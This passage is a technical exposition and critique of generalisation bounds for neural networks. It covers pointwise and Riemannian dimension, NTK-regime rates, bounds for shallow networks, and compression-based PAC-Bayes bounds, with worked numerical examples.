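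The union bound already allows this. For a class of K functions, it gives each one an equal share δ/K of the failure probability δ, but the shares don't have to be equal. Before seeing any data, choose a probability distribution π over the class, called the prior, and give f the share δπ(f). With probability at least 1 − δ, every function then satisfies

err(f) − err_S(f) ≤ √( (ln(1/π(f)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2m) ).

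In an uncountable class most single functions have prior weight zero, which makes this bound infinite. Li and Xu therefore use the prior weight of a neighbourhood. The pointwise dimension of f at scale ε is

ln( 1 / π(B(f, ε)) ),

where B(f, ε) is the set of functions within ε of f. They prove that with probability at least 1 − δ, for every f and every ε > 0,

err(f) − err_S(f) ≤ 1.25 · [ ε + √( (ln(1/π(B(f, ε))) + ln(J/δ)) / (2m) ) ],

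where J is 11 for 50,000 examples and grows like ln m. The distance between two functions here is the difference between their generalisation gaps. It is at most the average absolute difference between their losses on the sample plus the same average over the distribution.

The proof uses a PAC-Bayes theorem (PAC means "probably approximately correct"), which bounds the gap of a predictor drawn at random from a distribution μ. We may choose μ after seeing the data, but the bound grows with the Kullback–Leibler divergence of μ from the prior, which measures how much the two distributions differ. Li and Xu take μ to be the prior restricted to the ball around f. The divergence then equals the pointwise dimension, and every function in the ball has a gap within ε of f's.

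For example, suppose slopes range from −1 to 1, the distance between two slopes is their difference, and ε = 0.1. Under a uniform prior, a ball away from the ends has weight 0.1, so the pointwise dimension is ln 10 ≈ 2.3, the same as the metric entropy. If the prior instead puts half its weight on slopes between −0.1 and 0.1 and spreads the other half evenly over the whole range, the pointwise dimension falls to 0.6 at slope 0 and rises to 3.0 at slope ½. In a model with a thousand such parameters and an independent prior for each, it is about 600 when every slope is 0 and 3,000 when every slope is ½. A prior with more weight near the trained parameters makes the bound smaller there and raises it by at most ln 2 per parameter elsewhere.

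The covering number is what remains if we insist on one number for the whole class. Choose the prior that makes the largest pointwise dimension in the class as small as possible, and call the result D(ε). Then

ln N(2ε, F) ≤ D(ε) ≤ ln N(ε, F).

The right-hand inequality follows from spreading the prior evenly over the centres of a smallest ε-cover. Every ball of radius ε contains a centre, so it has weight at least 1/N(ε, F). The left-hand inequality follows from a largest packing at distance 2ε. The packing has at least N(2ε, F) members, and the balls of radius ε around them do not overlap, so at least one ball has weight at most 1/N(2ε, F).

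Li and Xu also prove a version that adds up contributions from all scales, as Dudley's integral does. Neither version is easy to evaluate for a network. One can estimate a pointwise dimension D by drawing functions from the prior until one lands in the ball, but this takes about e^D draws.

### Counting the directions that features occupy

Li and Xu bound the pointwise dimension of a fully connected network using the features that enter each layer, which are the previous layer's outputs on the training examples. They compare a trained network with a nearby one by changing the weights one layer at a time. At each step, the layer being changed still receives the trained network's features, so changing its weights has no effect in directions that those features do not span.

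Let λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … be the eigenvalues of the matrix of average products of the features. Each λ_k is the features' average squared size along one direction. Let q be L times the squared length of all the weights times the square of the most that later layers can magnify a change. Up to constants, the effective rank r is the number of directions with qλ_k ≥ ε²/2, and the effective dimension is

½ Σ ln( 8qλ_k / ε² ), summed over k = 1, …, r.

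Suppose the eigenvalues are 4, 1, 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001, with q = 1 and ε = 0.1. The threshold is 0.005, so the effective rank is 4. The effective dimension is half of 8.1 + 6.7 + 4.4 + 2.1, or about 10.6. If q is 100 instead, all six directions count, but the effective dimension is about 23, only about twice as large, because the eigenvalues shrink quickly.

The complexity of a layer with d inputs and d′ outputs is (d + d′) times its effective dimension. The d′ term arises because each output unit has its own weights along the active directions. The d term accounts for specifying which directions are active, since the prior cannot depend on the trained weights. A layer with 50 inputs, 50 outputs and the six eigenvalues above has a complexity of about 1,060 at q = 1. If all 50 eigenvalues were equal to 1, its complexity would be about 16,700.

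Li and Xu call the sum over all layers, plus small logarithmic terms, the Riemannian Dimension. They describe it as removing the explicit factor of L from the VC bound, but whether the bound avoids growing with L in this way depends on the eigenvalues. If the features have full rank and every layer magnifies changes by some factor above 1, ln q grows in proportion to the number of later layers. Summing over layers brings back the factor L, as in the rounding cover.

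### The figures for ResNets

In Li and Xu's experiment with CIFAR-10, the Riemannian Dimension falls as depth grows, apart from a rise at 32 layers. The measured generalisation gap also shrinks, while the VC figure for the whole class grows fortyfold. The third column below is the square root of the Riemannian Dimension divided by the 50,000 training images.

| Depth L | Riemannian Dimension | Bound on the gap, without constants | Sum of effective ranks |
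|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8.8 million | 13.3 | 23,432 |
| 32 | 10.0 million | 14.1 | 37,768 |
| 44 | 6.3 million | 11.3 | 27,564 |
| 56 | 5.2 million | 10.2 | 16,294 |
| 74 | 3.2 million | 8.0 | 11,401 |
| 110 | 2.6 million | 7.2 | 6,925 |

The bound is vacuous at every depth. With the explicit constants in Li and Xu's general theorem, it equals 0.88 times the third column plus 1.25ε, which is at least 6.4 at depth 110. To get below 1 with 50,000 images, the Riemannian Dimension would have to be less than 64,000, about a fortieth of its value at depth 110. With the dimension at its depth-110 value, getting below 1 would take more than two million images.

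The trend at least has the same direction as the measured gap, but it is hard to interpret because of how Li and Xu calculated the figures. To save memory, they estimated the eigenvalues from a random projection of the features onto at most an eighth as many dimensions, so the estimated effective rank cannot exceed an eighth of the number of features. At depths 20 and 32 it equals this maximum in all five layers they list, for example 2,048 of 16,384. The true ranks may be higher, and the rise at depth 32 may come only from the extra layers.

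The widths are a second problem. Each direction counted in the effective rank adds at least 0.69 to the effective dimension. By the theorem's formula, a layer with 16,384 incoming features and effective rank 2,048 contributes at least 23 million, yet the reported total for the depth-20 network is 8.8 million. Li and Xu must have used widths smaller than the number of features, perhaps the number of channels.

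At depth 110, the effective rank is zero in four of the five listed layers, including the layer that receives the images. The images are the same at every depth, so the fall in their effective rank from at least 384 to zero must come from a smaller q or a larger ε, not from learned features. Li and Xu choose q and ε separately for each network to minimise the bound.

These problems don't affect their experiment with fully connected networks on MNIST, where they calculated the full matrices. As the width of the last seven hidden layers grows from 64 to 4,096, the Riemannian Dimension falls from 64 million to 48 million, while the VC figure grows 23-fold. At width 4,096, the output features of each of those seven layers have an effective rank between 12 and 59. Most of the Riemannian Dimension comes from the first three weight layers, whose input features have much higher rank. With 60,000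 images, the bound is still about 28.

### What the training data can reveal

Li and Xu prove two bounds for networks. The first holds without special conditions, but it uses the features' average products over the whole distribution as well as over the sample, so it can't be calculated from the training data alone. The second uses only the training sample but requires a condition that they call a subspace isomorphism. The experiments evaluate a simplified form of the second bound.

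The condition has two parts. In the directions counted on the sample, the features' average squared size over the distribution must be at most a constant times their average squared size on the sample. In all other directions, their average squared size over the distribution must stay below a constant times the threshold for counting a direction. Both parts must hold for every layer, every scale ε and every weight setting within the allowed radius.

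This condition is demanding because a unit may be active only on inputs between the training examples. Its output is zero on the sample, so it adds no direction there, but it may be large on new inputs. Li and Xu leave open whether the condition follows from some natural regularity of the features. Until someone proves the condition, the figures in the table do not give a guarantee, even a vacuous one.

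The factor q also includes the maximum amount by which later layers can magnify a change near the trained weights. Li and Xu replace this with the product of the later layers' spectral norms. This is valid only if the product at the trained weights bounds the magnification throughout the relevant neighbourhood, which they do not show. Software for verifying networks could give sharper values. As with the VC figure, they treat each ResNet as fully connected.

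### Gradient descent near its starting point

Another approach is to bound only the part of the class that gradient descent reaches. In a very wide network with random starting weights, each weight needs to move only slightly to fit the data, and the output then changes almost linearly with the weights. Training is then close to fitting a linear model whose fixed features are the derivatives of the output with respect to the weights, taken at the starting weights. Researchers call this the neural tangent kernel (NTK) regime.

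Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification*, study this regime for two classes and the logistic loss. They assume that the inputs lie on the unit sphere and that a linear classifier on the starting features, with weights of total length 1, separates the training examples with margin γ. If the step size times the number of steps is proportional to m, the test loss averaged over the steps is at most of order

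L⁶ / (mγ²),

up to logarithms. The dependence on m and γ matches the best rate for linear classifiers with a margin. Earlier bounds for deep networks either shrank only like 1/√m or, for smooth activation functions, contained a factor exponential in L.

That exponential factor came from following a change in the weights through the network and multiplying by a constant at each layer. Li and colleagues avoid it by covering the input sphere. They first show that, for any N fixed inputs, the hidden outputs barely change during training if the width is at least of order L¹⁰ ln N times the squared distance that the weights may move. They then choose a cover of the sphere with N centres, fine enough that the result extends from the centres to every other input. N is exponential in L, but the required width depends on N only through its logarithm.

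The theorem on test loss requires an enormous width, of order m³L¹⁶d/γ⁸, where d is the number of inputs. For 10,000 examples, ten inputs, two hidden layers and γ = 0.1, this is about 7 × 10²⁵ units, ignoring constants and logarithms. The paper's comparison table lists only L¹⁶/γ⁸, which is enough for the result on training error.

The polynomial in L also grows quickly. L counts hidden layers in the paper, so going from two to ten multiplies L⁶ by 15,625. Li and colleagues tested their rate only on networks with one hidden layer of 128 units, so their experiment gives no evidence about depth. The test error in those networks was about 0.15d²/m, as the theory predicts for that data set.

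*Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks* gives a bound for networks with one hidden layer that does not require separable data or great width. The bound holds for every network in the class, whether or not gradient descent finds it, and for any Lipschitz activation function. Its first term measures the complexity of the functions that the output weights can form from the random starting features. Its second term depends on the path norm of the hidden weights' movement, which for a single output is Σⱼ |vⱼ| ‖wⱼ − wⱼ⁽⁰⁾‖, where vⱼ is a unit's outgoing weight and wⱼ⁽⁰⁾ its starting weights. A unit that stays at its starting weights adds nothing to this sum, however large those weights are. The width enters the second term only through a logarithm.

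The experiments separated handwritten 1s from 7s (13,007 images) and aeroplanes from cars (10,000 images). Widths ranged from 64 to 262,144 for the digits and up to 131,072 for the objects. The bound was the only one compared that stayed below 1 throughout, even for a network with more than 200 million parameters. A value just below 1 is still weak for two classes, because guessing is wrong only half the time. Training stopped once the training error fell below 0.1, which limits how far the weights move.

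### Bounds on compressed networks

PAC-Bayes and compression bounds have gone further. According to Li and Xu, early computable PAC-Bayes bounds used normal distributions over the weights for both the prior and the posterior μ. Dziugaite and Roy obtained non-vacuous bounds this way in 2017 for networks whose weights are drawn at random for each prediction.

A compression bound applies to a single fixed network. If we choose a coding scheme before seeing the data and give a function with a code of C bits a prior weight π(f) of about 2^(−C), then ln(1/π(f)) is about C ln 2. With 10,000 examples, a 100-bit function therefore has a generalisation gap of at most about 0.06.

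Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, apply this to language models with billions of parameters. They improve a pre-trained model by reinforcement learning, using a program to check each answer. They need to encode only the change to the weights, because the pre-trained model is fixed in advance.

They first train a teacher model without worrying about its size, then train a student to imitate it. The student's update consists of a few trainable numbers, sometimes only one, multiplied by fixed random matrices. Finally, they round those numbers to a small set of values. The bound's complexity term depends only on the final code, so the search for it can be as elaborate as they like. On average, the student's update compresses to about 1/14,800 of the size of the teacher's.

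Language models choose their words at random, which adds a second source of error. Zhu and colleagues treat the random numbers behind these choices as an extra input, drawn independently of the model, so each answer becomes a fixed function of the prompt and the random numbers. The standard argument then applies, and sampling more answers per prompt makes this second error small.

The guaranteed accuracy on mathematics, programming, general-knowledge questions and database queries is 9–51% above that of the pre-trained model and within 6–11% of the fine-tuned model's measured accuracy. The guarantee covers the compressed student on new prompts from the same distribution, but not the larger teacher. The student keeps 84–97% of the performance of ordinary fine-tuning. The theorem doesn't explain why the pre-trained model works, since the bound does not count that model's parameters or depth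 as complexity.

Compression can reduce accuracy more for networks trained from scratch. Zhang and Louis examined a state-of-the-art compression bound from 2022 and found that the compressed network had a large training error, which enters the bound directly, although the original networks often fit their training data almost perfectly. The complexity term stayed nearly flat as the training set grew, so they argue that such a bound reflects how good the compression is more than why the original network generalises. A different PAC-Bayes bound, based on the probability that randomly chosen parameters fit the training data, was also tight and reproduced how the error falls with more data.
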